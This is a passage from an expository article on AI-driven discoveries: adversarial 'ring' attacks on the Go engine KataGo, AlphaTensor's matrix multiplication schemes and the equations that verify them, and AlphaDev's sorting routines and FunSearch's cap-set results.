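In 2019, KataGo's developers trained it on this one problem for a week, starting about 70% of its practice games from positions in the problem. Many of these positions came from human solutions, but the developers didn't label the moves people thought best. KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves that would turn a 3-point win for Black into a win for White by 1 or 2 points. Early human study supported these moves, but Jane Street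 did not call the problem solved because KataGo's estimates were still badly wrong in a few variations.

### Rings of stones that engines think are safe

Wang and colleagues searched for such failures by training a second program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

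The attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs. Against KataGo, it builds a small group and gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around that group. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to the ring several times, because information travels around the ring and the network doesn't detect when that information has returned to its starting point.

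KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person. With 10 million simulations, which could take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot online, including some in which the bot began with nine extra stones. People have used the same trick to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so separately trained engines share this weakness.

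KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but further training let it win 47% of games against an updated network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each time training an attacker against the defended engine:

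| Engine under attack | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in May 2024, with extra training on known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new engine with a different type of network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The last result shows that the usual type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which an engine only faces opponents that play as it does. They also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a dead group comes back to life. This trick won 91% of games against a late-2023 network, though at a much lower search setting.

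In an interview with Lantz (2026), the Go teacher Nate Morse says the obvious ring attacks no longer work on KataGo. He expects there are many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand. This is an informed opinion, not a test result. Earlier patches also stopped the known attacks but failed against newly trained ones.

These rings are very rare in normal play, so they give little reason to doubt KataGo's approval of move 37. But they mean that several engines can all be wrong about a position even when they agree and each is 99% confident.

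### Shin Jinseo against KataGo in July 2026

The top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match without using the ring trick. Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning Black places two stones before White's first move. Morse values this handicap at about 18.5 points. At the start of the third game, KataGo estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99%, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

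KataGo's first move in game 1 was a distant approach to a corner, so odd that Morse thought the engine was in handicap mode, which favours moves that a weaker opponent will find hard to answer. That mode was apparently off, and Morse can't explain the move. Shin also concluded that KataGo was playing to exploit a human. In response, Shin defended too much, then attacked too hard to make up for it, which contributed to the loss.

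Shin opened game 2 with a long, complicated corner sequence that fills much of the board and that top players know from study, and won by 4.5 points. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) calls this the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game. Shin won game 3, which had little fighting, by 11.5 points.

KataGo began each game far behind, so Shin's wins don't show that it blundered. Even a perfect player would presumably lose from there if Shin made few enough mistakes. The margins are more informative. Shin lost about 14 points of his 18.5-point lead in game 2 but only 7 in game 3. White normally receives roughly seven points for moving second, so game 3 alone would suggest that Shin could play KataGo almost evenly. Morse points this out but doesn't believe it, noting that professionals win only about 10% of their casual games against FineArt with the same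 handicap.

The conditions also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports. Three games under these settings are weak evidence of how often KataGo misjudges a position in analysis with a long search.

Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and perhaps much closer, because top engines can barely gain anything against each other. But engines that share a blind spot won't exploit it, so their close games may partly reflect shared errors.

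### What would count as proof

A proof that a move wins must include a good reply to every move the opponent could make, at every turn until the result is certain. With about 250 legal moves per turn, covering just five of the opponent's turns takes about a trillion variations, and most of the game was still to come after move 37.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved problems about whether a group can survive on the full-sized board. The solvers work out which area can affect the answer and ignore moves elsewhere, which makes proof possible.

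In late endgames, once safe stones separate the remaining open areas, a solver can analyse each area on its own and combine the results, so the work adds up across areas instead of multiplying. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver, which can handle puzzles more than 60 moves long, to grade KataGo's moves. On 22 difficult puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo found a winning move 73.6% of the time with 100 simulations. More search improved the results at first, then made them worse. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo had nearly settled on a losing move after 25,600 simulations, and searching past 200,000 did not correct it. On an easier set of positions that were winning for KataGo, it beat the solver in 90.8% of games.

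Exact solvers exist only for small boards and for positions where a solver can ignore most of the board or divide it into separate parts. At move 37, neither was possible because most of the board was empty and the open areas still affected one another.

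## AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication algorithms of 2022 and the equations that prove them

An algorithm for multiplying small matrices is far easier to check than a Go move, because it is correct exactly when it satisfies a finite list of equations. In October 2022, DeepMind published thousands of such algorithms that AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaGo, had found. One of them multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than a method from 1969 needs when applied repeatedly. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, a limit that some accounts of the result left out.

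### Why the number of multiplications matters

The standard method computes each entry of a matrix product from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. For 2×2 matrices *A* and *B* with product *C*, the top left entry is *c*₁₁ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁. The other three entries have the same form, so the method takes eight multiplications and four additions. For *n*×*n* matrices, it takes *n*³ multiplications.

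Saving one multiplication at the price of a dozen extra additions is a poor bargain if the entries are single numbers. It pays when the entries are themselves large matrices. A programmer can cut a big matrix into four blocks and treat it as a 2×2 matrix of blocks. Adding two blocks of size 1,000×1,000 takes a million additions, but multiplying them by the standard method takes a billion multiplications, so the number of block multiplications determines almost the whole cost. The method must keep every entry of *A* to the left of every entry of *B*, because reversing the order of two blocks usually changes their product. (An older 4×4 method with 48 multiplications breaks this condition, so it doesn't work on blocks.)

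In 1968, according to *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016), Volker Strassen set out to prove that the standard method was optimal. Strassen expected this to be difficult, began with the 2×2 case, and found a way to do it with seven products:

- *m*₁ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂)
- *m*₂ = (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂)*b*₁₁
- *m*₃ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂)
- *m*₄ = *a*₂₂(*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁)
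- *m*₅ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂
- *m*₆ = (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂)
- *m*₇ = (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂)

The entries of *C* are sums and differences of these products:

- *c*₁₁ = *m*₁ + *m*₄ − *m*₅ + *m*₇
- *c*₁₂ = *m*₃ + *m*₅
- *c*₂₁ = *m*₂ + *m*₄
- *c*₂₂ = *m*₁ − *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₆

Expanding the four parts of *c*₁₁ gives:

- *m*₁ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₂₂*b*₁₁ + *a*₂₂*b*₂₂
- *m*₄ = *a*₂₂*b*₂₁ − *a*₂₂*b*₁₁
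- −*m*₅ = −*a*₁₁*b*₂₂ − *a*₁₂*b*₂₂
- *m*₇ = *a*₁₂*b*₂₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂ − *a*₂₂*b*₂₁ − *a*₂₂*b*₂₂

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, which leaves *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁, as required.

Each time the size of the matrices doubles, Strassen's method needs seven times as many multiplications, instead of eight. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten rounds take about 282 million multiplications, against 1.07 billion for the standard method. For *N*×*N* matrices, the number grows as *N*<sup>2.807</sup>, compared with *N*<sup>3</sup> for the standard method. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so two rounds take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

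### Matrix multiplication as a tensor

A computer can search for such methods more easily if the problem is expressed as filling in numbers. The matrix multiplication tensor is a three-dimensional array with one position for every combination of an entry of *A*, an entry of *B* and an entry of *C*. A position holds 1 if the product of the *A* and *B* entries is one of the terms added to make the *C* entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, the array is 4×4×4, and 8 of its 64 positions hold a 1. For 4×4 matrices, it is 16×16×16, and 64 of its 4,096 positions hold a 1.

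Each of Strassen's products corresponds to a simpler array, which mathematicians call a rank-one term. Three lists of coefficients describe it: **u** for the entries of *A* in the product, **v** for the entries of *B*, and **w** for the outputs that use the product. Every position of the term holds one number from each list, multiplied together. For *m*₃ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂), which enters *c*₁₂ and *c*₂₂ with a plus sign, the lists are:

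- **u** = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- **v** = (0, 1, 0, −1)
- **w** = (0, 1, 0, 1)

This term has four nonzero positions, but only one (*a*₁₁ with *b*₁₂ in *c*₁₂) belongs in the matrix multiplication tensor. Other terms cancel the remaining three. Strassen's method is correct because its seven terms add up exactly to that tensor.

A tensor's rank is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it. For matrix multiplication, this is the smallest number of multiplications in any method that multiplies combinations of entries of *A* by combinations of entries of *B*. The rank for 2×2 matrices is 7, since Shmuel Winograd proved soon after Strassen's discovery that six multiplications are not enough.

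### TensorGame, a game for one player

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for rank-one terms into a game called TensorGame:

1. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers, which starts as the matrix multiplication tensor.
2. A move is a choice of the three lists **u**, **v** and **w**. In ordinary arithmetic, the coefficients typically come from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.
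3. The program subtracts the resulting rank-one term from the board.
4. The player receives a reward of −1 for the move.
5. The game ends when every position holds 0. The terms subtracted so far then add up to the starting tensor, so the list of moves is a correct algorithm, with one multiplication per move.

The program also stops a game that reaches a maximum number of moves. The player then receives a penalty equal to an upper limit on the number of terms still needed to clear the board.

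The standard method for 2×2 matrices removes a single 1 with each move and takes eight moves. In Strassen's method, playing *m*₃ first clears one of the eight ones but fills three empty positions, leaving ten nonzero numbers on the board. A player who judged moves by how much they cleared would reject this one, although it leads to a win in seven moves.

AlphaTensor chose its moves by tree search guided by a neural network, as AlphaGo did. The network takes the current board and produces a sample of promising moves and an estimate of the reward still to come. Unlike AlphaGo's policy network, it can't give a probability to every move, because a move in the 4×4 game sets 48 coefficients with five possible values each, which makes more than 10³³ possible moves. The reward estimate is deliberately optimistic. The network predicts a range of outcomes, and the search uses the average of the best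 quarter, because the researchers value a single very short game more than a good average.

AlphaTensor had few good solutions to learn from. Because adding terms together is far easier than splitting a tensor into few terms, Fawzi and colleagues generated random terms, added them up and gave the network the sum as a problem with a known solution. They made five million of these synthetic demonstrations. Training on both the demonstrations and AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone, even though random tensors differ from the ones that describe matrix multiplication.

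The team also had AlphaTensor play the same problem in many forms. A change of basis rewrites the tensor in different coordinates, which changes its entries but not its rank. The researchers typically used about 100,000 such versions. A short game in any of them converts back into an algorithm in the original coordinates. The converted coefficients can lie outside the range from −2 to 2, so the team could find algorithms that the original form of the game excludes.

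Training took about a week. AlphaTensor started with no known algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's algorithm and Laderman's 1976 method for 3×3 matrices, which uses 23 multiplications.

### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A scheme is a complete list of the products to compute and the outputs each one contributes to.

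Multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix takes 100 multiplications by the standard method, and people had reduced this to 80 (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*). AlphaTensor found a method that needs 76. This saving was larger than the one for 4×4 matrices, and the method works for any numbers. But applying it repeatedly to large matrices gives an exponent of about 2.82, slightly worse than Strassen's.

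For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found no scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 with exactly 49, no two of which are related by a symmetry of the problem. According to Fawzi and colleagues, the only one known before was Strassen's method applied twice. The variety was surprising because for 2×2 matrices, Strassen's scheme is essentially the only one with seven multiplications.

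The usefulness of the 47-multiplication scheme is more doubtful than its correctness. In arithmetic modulo 2, a multiplication and an addition each take one logic gate. The blog post *Matrix multiplication update* gives 64 multiplications and 48 additions for the standard 4×4 method, and 49 and 165 for two rounds of Strassen. A commenter there counted 340 additions in AlphaTensor's scheme. By that count, the scheme would take 387 operations to multiply a single pair of 4×4 matrices, compared with 112 for the standard method.

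Any advantage has to come from repeated use on large matrices, where the exponent is 2.778, compared with Strassen's 2.807. According to the same blog post, an earlier scheme by Smirnov for 3×3 by 3×6 matrices has an even lower exponent of 2.774.

To find algorithms that run fast in practice, Fawzi and colleagues changed the reward to include measured running time on a particular chip. For large matrices, the resulting schemes were 10–20% faster than commonly used methods. One scheme uses the same number of multiplications as two rounds of Strassen's algorithm and requires more additions, but it ran faster because the compiler could combine its operations efficiently. These gains depend on the chip and the software, so they have to be confirmed by measurement rather than proof.

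### The equations that settle correctness

Suppose a scheme has *R* products, and write *u*ᵣ(*a*) for the coefficient of entry *a* in product number *r*, with *v*ᵣ(*b*) and *w*ᵣ(*c*) for the other two lists. The scheme is correct if and only if, for every choice of *a*, *b* and *c*,

*u*₁(*a*)*v*₁(*b*)*w*₁(*c*) + … + *u*_R(*a*)*v*_R(*b*)*w*_R(*c*) = 1 if *ab* belongs in *c*, and 0 if it doesn't.

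Mathematicians call these the Brent equations. There is one for each position in the tensor, so 2×2 matrices have 4³ = 64 equations and 4×4 matrices have 16³ = 4,096. The expansion of *c*₁₁ above covered 16 of Strassen's 64 equations, with two coefficients equal to 1 and the other fourteen equal to 0.

The equations are enough to prove the scheme correct because the left side of each is the coefficient of *ab* in the scheme's formula for *c*. If every coefficient is right, the formula is right for all matrices. The equations are also necessary. If one fails, the scheme gives the wrong value for *c* when *A* is zero except for a 1 at entry *a* and *B* is zero except for a 1 at entry *b*.

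For the 47-multiplication scheme, each equation adds up 47 terms, for a total of fewer than 200,000. An ordinary computer can check all the equations in well under a second. The check is exact, and it doesn't require trusting the neural network, its training or DeepMind, because DeepMind published the coefficients and anyone can substitute them into the equations. AlphaTensor also had no scoring error to exploit in the game, because the board reaches zero only when every equation holds.

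The equations don't show that a scheme is new or that no shorter one exists. Checking them in one arithmetic also doesn't necessarily prove that they hold in another.

### Why 47 works modulo 2 but not for ordinary numbers

In arithmetic modulo 2,

(*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + *y*²,

so one multiplication does the work of two. For ordinary numbers, the left side has an extra 2*xy*. With *x* = *y* = 1, it equals 4 and the right side equals 2. Modulo 2 the difference disappears, because every even number counts as 0. Changing a sign doesn't help, since (*x* − *y*)² is wrong by −2*xy*.

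The 47-multiplication scheme has the same problem on a larger scale. Modulo 2, an equation whose terms should add up to 0 also holds if they add up to 2 or 4, and one whose terms should add up to 1 also holds if they add up to 3.

A scheme found modulo 2 can sometimes be repaired to work for ordinary numbers. For example, the identity (*x* + *y*) + *y* = *x* holds modulo 2, and it becomes true for ordinary numbers with a minus sign before the last *y*. Mathematicians look for such repairs systematically with a method called Hensel lifting. They first try to add 0 or 2 to each coefficient so that the equations hold modulo 4, then 0 or 4 so that they hold modulo 8, and so on. Each round requires solving a set of linear equations. After enough rounds, they can often recognise the whole numbers or fractions that the coefficients are approaching, and they check these in the original equations.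 *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that this succeeds in most cases, which is one reason researchers search modulo 2.

Readers could easily miss that the 47 scheme has this limit. DeepMind's announcement mentions it once, in the phrase "in a finite field", without explaining that this excludes ordinary numbers. It also describes the AI-designed algorithms in general as outperforming human-designed ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains the limit clearly, but the caption to its video says only that AlphaTensor surpassed Strassen's algorithm in some cases. Even if every report gave the number 47 correctly, a reader could conclude that computers could now multiply any two 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications.

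### The reply by Kauers and Moosbauer

Three days after DeepMind's paper came out, two mathematicians in Linz improved on one of AlphaTensor's records with a search that used no neural network. Their note, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022), refers to AlphaTensor's algorithm by the initials of the DeepMind paper's 13 authors. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor had lowered the record from 98 multiplications to 96. Kauers and Moosbauer started from its scheme and reached 95 after a few seconds of computation.

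Kauers and Moosbauer explained their method two months later in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). It starts from a correct scheme and makes small random changes that keep it correct. The main change, a flip, applies to two products that share a factor. If one output uses *pq* and another uses *ps*, the program can replace *pq* with *p*(*q* + *s*) and subtract *ps* from the first output. The number of multiplications stays the same, but after many flips two products may become similar enough to merge into one. A search of 100 million steps takes minutes and needs almost no memory.

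The same flip search also produced a 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2. This time Kauers and Moosbauer started from the standard 64-multiplication method, and after about a week of computation they found a scheme that wasn't equivalent to AlphaTensor's. AlphaTensor's scheme was a valuable starting point for 5×5 matrices, since the search reached only 97 multiplications from the standard method. Its only contribution to the 4×4 search was showing that fewer than 49 multiplications was possible.

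Kauers and Moosbauer went on to collect more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications. None of them could be lifted even from modulo 2 to modulo 4. For other sizes lifting worked, and they set two new records for ordinary numbers:

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Record before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
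| 4×4 by 4×4 | Ordinary | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

AlphaTensor's 76-multiplication algorithm for 4×5 by 5×5 matrices held up better than most of its results. *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025) reports flip searches that found schemes with as few as 74 multiplications modulo 2. None of the schemes with 74 or 75 could be lifted from modulo 2, but some with 76 could.

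Later searches have mostly used flips. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) attribute the current records modulo 2 for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices to flips. Their program makes more than a billion search steps a second on one graphics processor. The record for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 is still 47 multiplications, but Medley and colleagues test the speed of two versions of their program by having each find such a scheme.

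### Whether specialists thought 49 was optimal

The rule that AlphaTensor broke, that 4×4 matrices need 49 multiplications, was an unbeaten record rather than a proven minimum. By 2022, mathematicians had proved the minimum for 2×2 matrices and a few small rectangular cases, but Kauers and Moosbauer list 49 only as the best known number for 4×4 matrices.

Kauers and Moosbauer nevertheless believed that nobody could beat two rounds of Strassen for 4×4 matrices, so they hadn't tried that size before AlphaTensor's result, even though they had a suitable search program. Kauers told Quanta Magazine that they could have found a better scheme earlier if they had known one existed. They later called the reduction to 47 "unexpected". It is harder to tell how widely others shared the belief. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who jointly held the record for very large matrices, both commented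 on AlphaTensor's work, but not in a way that shows what they had expected for 4×4 matrices. Alman called it "a very neat result", while Vassilevska Williams found it "a little overhyped".

The 4×4 record was weaker than its 53 years suggested. Fawzi and colleagues knew of no earlier computer search that could handle the 4×4 tensor, yet a week of conventional computing was then enough to match their result. The record had lasted partly because people who could have tested it expected to fail.

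AlphaTensor also broke the rule only modulo 2. For ordinary numbers, 49 multiplications remained the record for methods that work on blocks until 2025, when schemes with 48 appeared. The failed attempts at lifting don't rule out 47 for ordinary numbers, because a scheme with fractions such as 1/2 has no counterpart modulo 2, and a search modulo 2 can't find it. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 47 for ordinary or complex numbers as an unsolved problem and notes that few people believe 48 is the minimum.

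Proving that a record is optimal takes far more work than checking that a scheme is correct. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, proved that Laderman's 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices are the minimum modulo 2. A scheme with 22 multiplications would use 22 combinations of the first matrix's entries, one for each multiplication. Symmetry and several other constraints left 75,327,600 possible sets of combinations, and a computer search showed that none could be completed to a correct scheme. Tomar checked the argument in Lean.

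The result also covers schemes with whole-number coefficients, because replacing each coefficient by its remainder modulo 2 turns such a scheme into one that works modulo 2. Any machine-generated 3×3 scheme of either kind with 22 multiplications would therefore be wrong. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) reports that when fractions are allowed, the minimum is still unknown but lies between 21 and 23.

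## AlphaDev and FunSearch in 2023, from sorting code to cap sets and bin packing

In 2023, Google DeepMind turned from matrix multiplication to searching for computer programs. AlphaDev, announced in June, produced slightly shorter machine code for sorting a few numbers. FunSearch, published in December, used a language model to write small programs and produced two main results. The much stronger one is a set of points larger than any that mathematicians had found, which a short calculation proves valid. The other is a bin-packing rule that contradicts the usual advice and beats it in some tests but does much worse in others.

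### AlphaDev's missing instruction

A program that sorts a long list usually splits it into short pieces and sorts those with small fixed routines, so these routines run extremely often. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev wrote such routines in assembly language, where each line is one instruction to the processor. Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev played a single-player game. Each move added an instruction, and the reward depended on whether the code sorted a set of test lists and on how short or fast it was.

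The usual routine for sorting three numbers A, B and C makes three comparisons and swaps two numbers whenever they are in the wrong order. The first comparison orders B and C, so B is no larger than C from then on. The second puts the smaller of A and C in first place. The third compares that number with B, leaving the smallest of the three in first place.

AlphaDev's code puts only the smaller of A and B there. It can ignore C because the first comparison has already put B and C in order, so C is never smaller than B. For 7, 8 and 3, that comparison swaps the 8 and the 3, and the step then compares 7 with 3 and gives 3. Without the earlier swap, it would wrongly give 7. Leaving out C saves one instruction that copies a value, which shortens the routine from 18 instructions to 17.

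Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, liken the step to AlphaGo's move 37 because it "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". The comparison is limited because one line of reasoning proves the shortcut correct, while the case for move 37 rests on other engines' evaluations. AlphaDev also went against programmers' habits more than their beliefs, since they normally write the same block of four instructions for each comparison and keep the blocks intact.

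A finite test can prove a whole sorting routine correct because the code only compares numbers and moves them, so only their order matters. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, points out that three numbers have 13 possible orders if ties count: six without ties, six with two equal numbers and one with all three equal. Testing the six orders without ties is not quite enough, although Ullrich and Hack (2024) argue in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that it is. Code that copies a value only when one number is strictly smaller or larger than another copies nothing when the two are equal, so it can pass all six tests and still fail on a tie.

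To measure speed, Mankowitz and colleagues ran routines on 10,000 random inputs at a time across 100 machines and took the fifth percentile of the timings, assuming that interference from other programs mostly slows code down. For routines without branches (points where the next instruction depends on the data), they mainly aimed for short code, since they had found that length and running time were correlated in such routines.

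LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, adopted the routines for three, four and five numbers in its standard C++ library, the first change to that code in over a decade. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the shortcut and the new code's avoidance of branches, so these figures overstate what the shortcut alone achieved. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that the routines made quicksort, a standard sorting program, at most about 1.25 times as fast on random lists. This peak gain was for lists of 10,000 numbers, and it shrank on longer lists.

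The minimum of 17 instructions holds only for restricted kinds of programs. Mankowitz and colleagues had searched roughly 10³² programs to prove that minimum, but in July 2023 Neri published a 14-instruction version that uses a loop and a 15-instruction version that uses a lookup table and more complex instructions. Ullrich and Hack later confirmed the minimum of 17 for programs limited to simple copy, compare and conditional-copy instructions, which they presume were the ones DeepMind allowed.

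Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's took 6–29% longer in Neri's six tests. Ullrich and Hack generated all 5,602 of the shortest programs and timed them along with some written by people. AlphaDev's ranked 1,494th, taking 6.7 milliseconds compared with 5.8 for the fastest, but inside a complete quicksort program it was less than 4% slower than the fastest. In their tests, Neri's code was slower than AlphaDev's when run alone but faster inside quicksort. AlphaDev's routine is correct and quick, but it was not the fastest in any of these tests.

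### How FunSearch writes programs

FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, starts from a skeleton that people write. This is a fixed program that builds a solution step by step, taking the option with the highest priority each time. FunSearch changes only the short function that calculates the priorities. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop of four steps:

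1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring those that are short and score well, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
2. A language model writes a new version to follow them.
3. The scorer runs the skeleton with the new function and grades the result. It discards functions that crash, take too long or produce something invalid.
4. The new function joins the population, from which FunSearch draws later prompts.

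FunSearch splits the population into separate groups, called islands, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

The language model was Codey, Google's model for writing code, with no extra training on these problems. A typical result took about a million attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little knowledge of the mathematics and mainly supplied varied, working code "with occasionally interesting ideas". But when they replaced the model with random edits to the code, the search did clearly worse, even after more than 50 million programs. It also did much worse without the skeleton or without feeding good programs back into the prompts.

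### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in every direction, chosen so that no three lie on a line. Each point is a list of coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. Lines can wrap around the edge of the grid, so some don't look straight in a drawing.

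In two dimensions there are nine points. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are a cap set, because the point that would complete a line is missing for each of the six pairs:

| Pair | Point that completes the line |
|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | (0,2) |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | (2,0) |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | (2,2) |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | (2,2) |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | (1,2) |

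The right-hand column contains all five of the remaining points in the grid, so adding any of them would create a line.

The largest possible size rises to 9, 20, 45 and 112 in dimensions 3 to 6. For higher dimensions, mathematicians have only the largest examples found so far. In dimension 8, where the grid has 6,561 points, the largest had 496, and they had built it by combining cap sets from lower dimensions in a complicated way.

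FunSearch's skeleton for the cap set problem sorts all the points by priority, then adds each one in order unless it would complete a line. The first priority function gave every point a 0. FunSearch later found one that produced a set of 512 points, although only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

Because the output was a program, the researchers could look for a pattern in it. The priority of a point depended on whether certain pairs of coordinates matched, such as the second and the last. They used this pattern to describe the set by hand as four groups of 128 points, and noticed that it closely resembled the Hill cap, the known 112-point set in dimension 6.

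### The exact check on 512 points

Any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line. If the two have the same value in a coordinate, the third has that value too. If their values differ, the third has the remaining value. For example:

- First point: (0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1)
- Second point: (1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 1, 0)
- Completing point: (2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2)

Each coordinate of the completing point is −(*x* + *y*) modulo 3, where *x* and *y* are the two given points' values in that coordinate.

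A program first confirms that the 512 points are all different. For each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, it then computes the third point that would complete a line and looks it up in the set. If none of these third points is in the set, the set contains no line. An ordinary computer does this in well under a second.

The calculation proves that a cap set with 512 points exists in dimension 8, but the maximum size is unknown and could be larger. The result didn't overturn any belief about the right answer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that mathematicians have no consensus on how large cap sets should be, so 496 was only the largest size anyone had found.

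### The growth rate of cap sets

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow as the dimension rises. Two cap sets can be combined into a larger one by joining the coordinates of every point in the first to those of every point in the second. The dimensions add and the sizes multiply, so combining the 112-point cap set in dimension 6 with itself gives 112² = 12,544 points in dimension 12. A cap set of size *s* in dimension *n* therefore guarantees a growth factor of at least the *n*th root of *s* per dimension. The capacity *C* is the highest growth factor that cap sets can reach or approach.

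The 512-point set doesn't improve the lower bound on *C*, because the eighth root of 512 is about 2.181, while the sixth root of 112 is already about 2.196. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are collections of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s that describe how to combine small cap sets more efficiently. In 2022, one of these admissible sets raised the lower bound to 2.2180.

FunSearch first found an admissible set that gave a bound of 2.2184. The researchers read the program and saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. Fewer than 1% of admissible sets of this kind have that symmetry, but three of the five runs succeeded, and all three found a symmetric set. The researchers then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made much larger ones feasible, and reached 2.2194 and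 then 2.2202. The last bound uses a set of 237,984 lists. To accept it, a mathematician has to check that set and rely on an earlier theorem that turns admissible sets into cap sets.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years. In dimension 1,000, replacing 2.2180 with 2.2202 multiplies the guaranteed size by about 2.7. The best proven upper bound on *C* is 2.756, so most of the uncertainty remains.

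*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raised the lower bound to 2.2203 and matched the 512 points in dimension 8. The system uses the language model to write a program with adjustable parts, then searches combinations of those parts without calling the model again, which cut the number of calls by a factor of up to about 100. Part of the gain came from existing human knowledge, because the prompt specified which relationships between coordinates to use.

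### A packing rule that avoids moderately tight fits

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, each item has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The first-fit rule uses the first bin with enough room. The best-fit rule uses the bin that would have the least room left afterwards, and it is the usual advice because it works well on many kinds of input.

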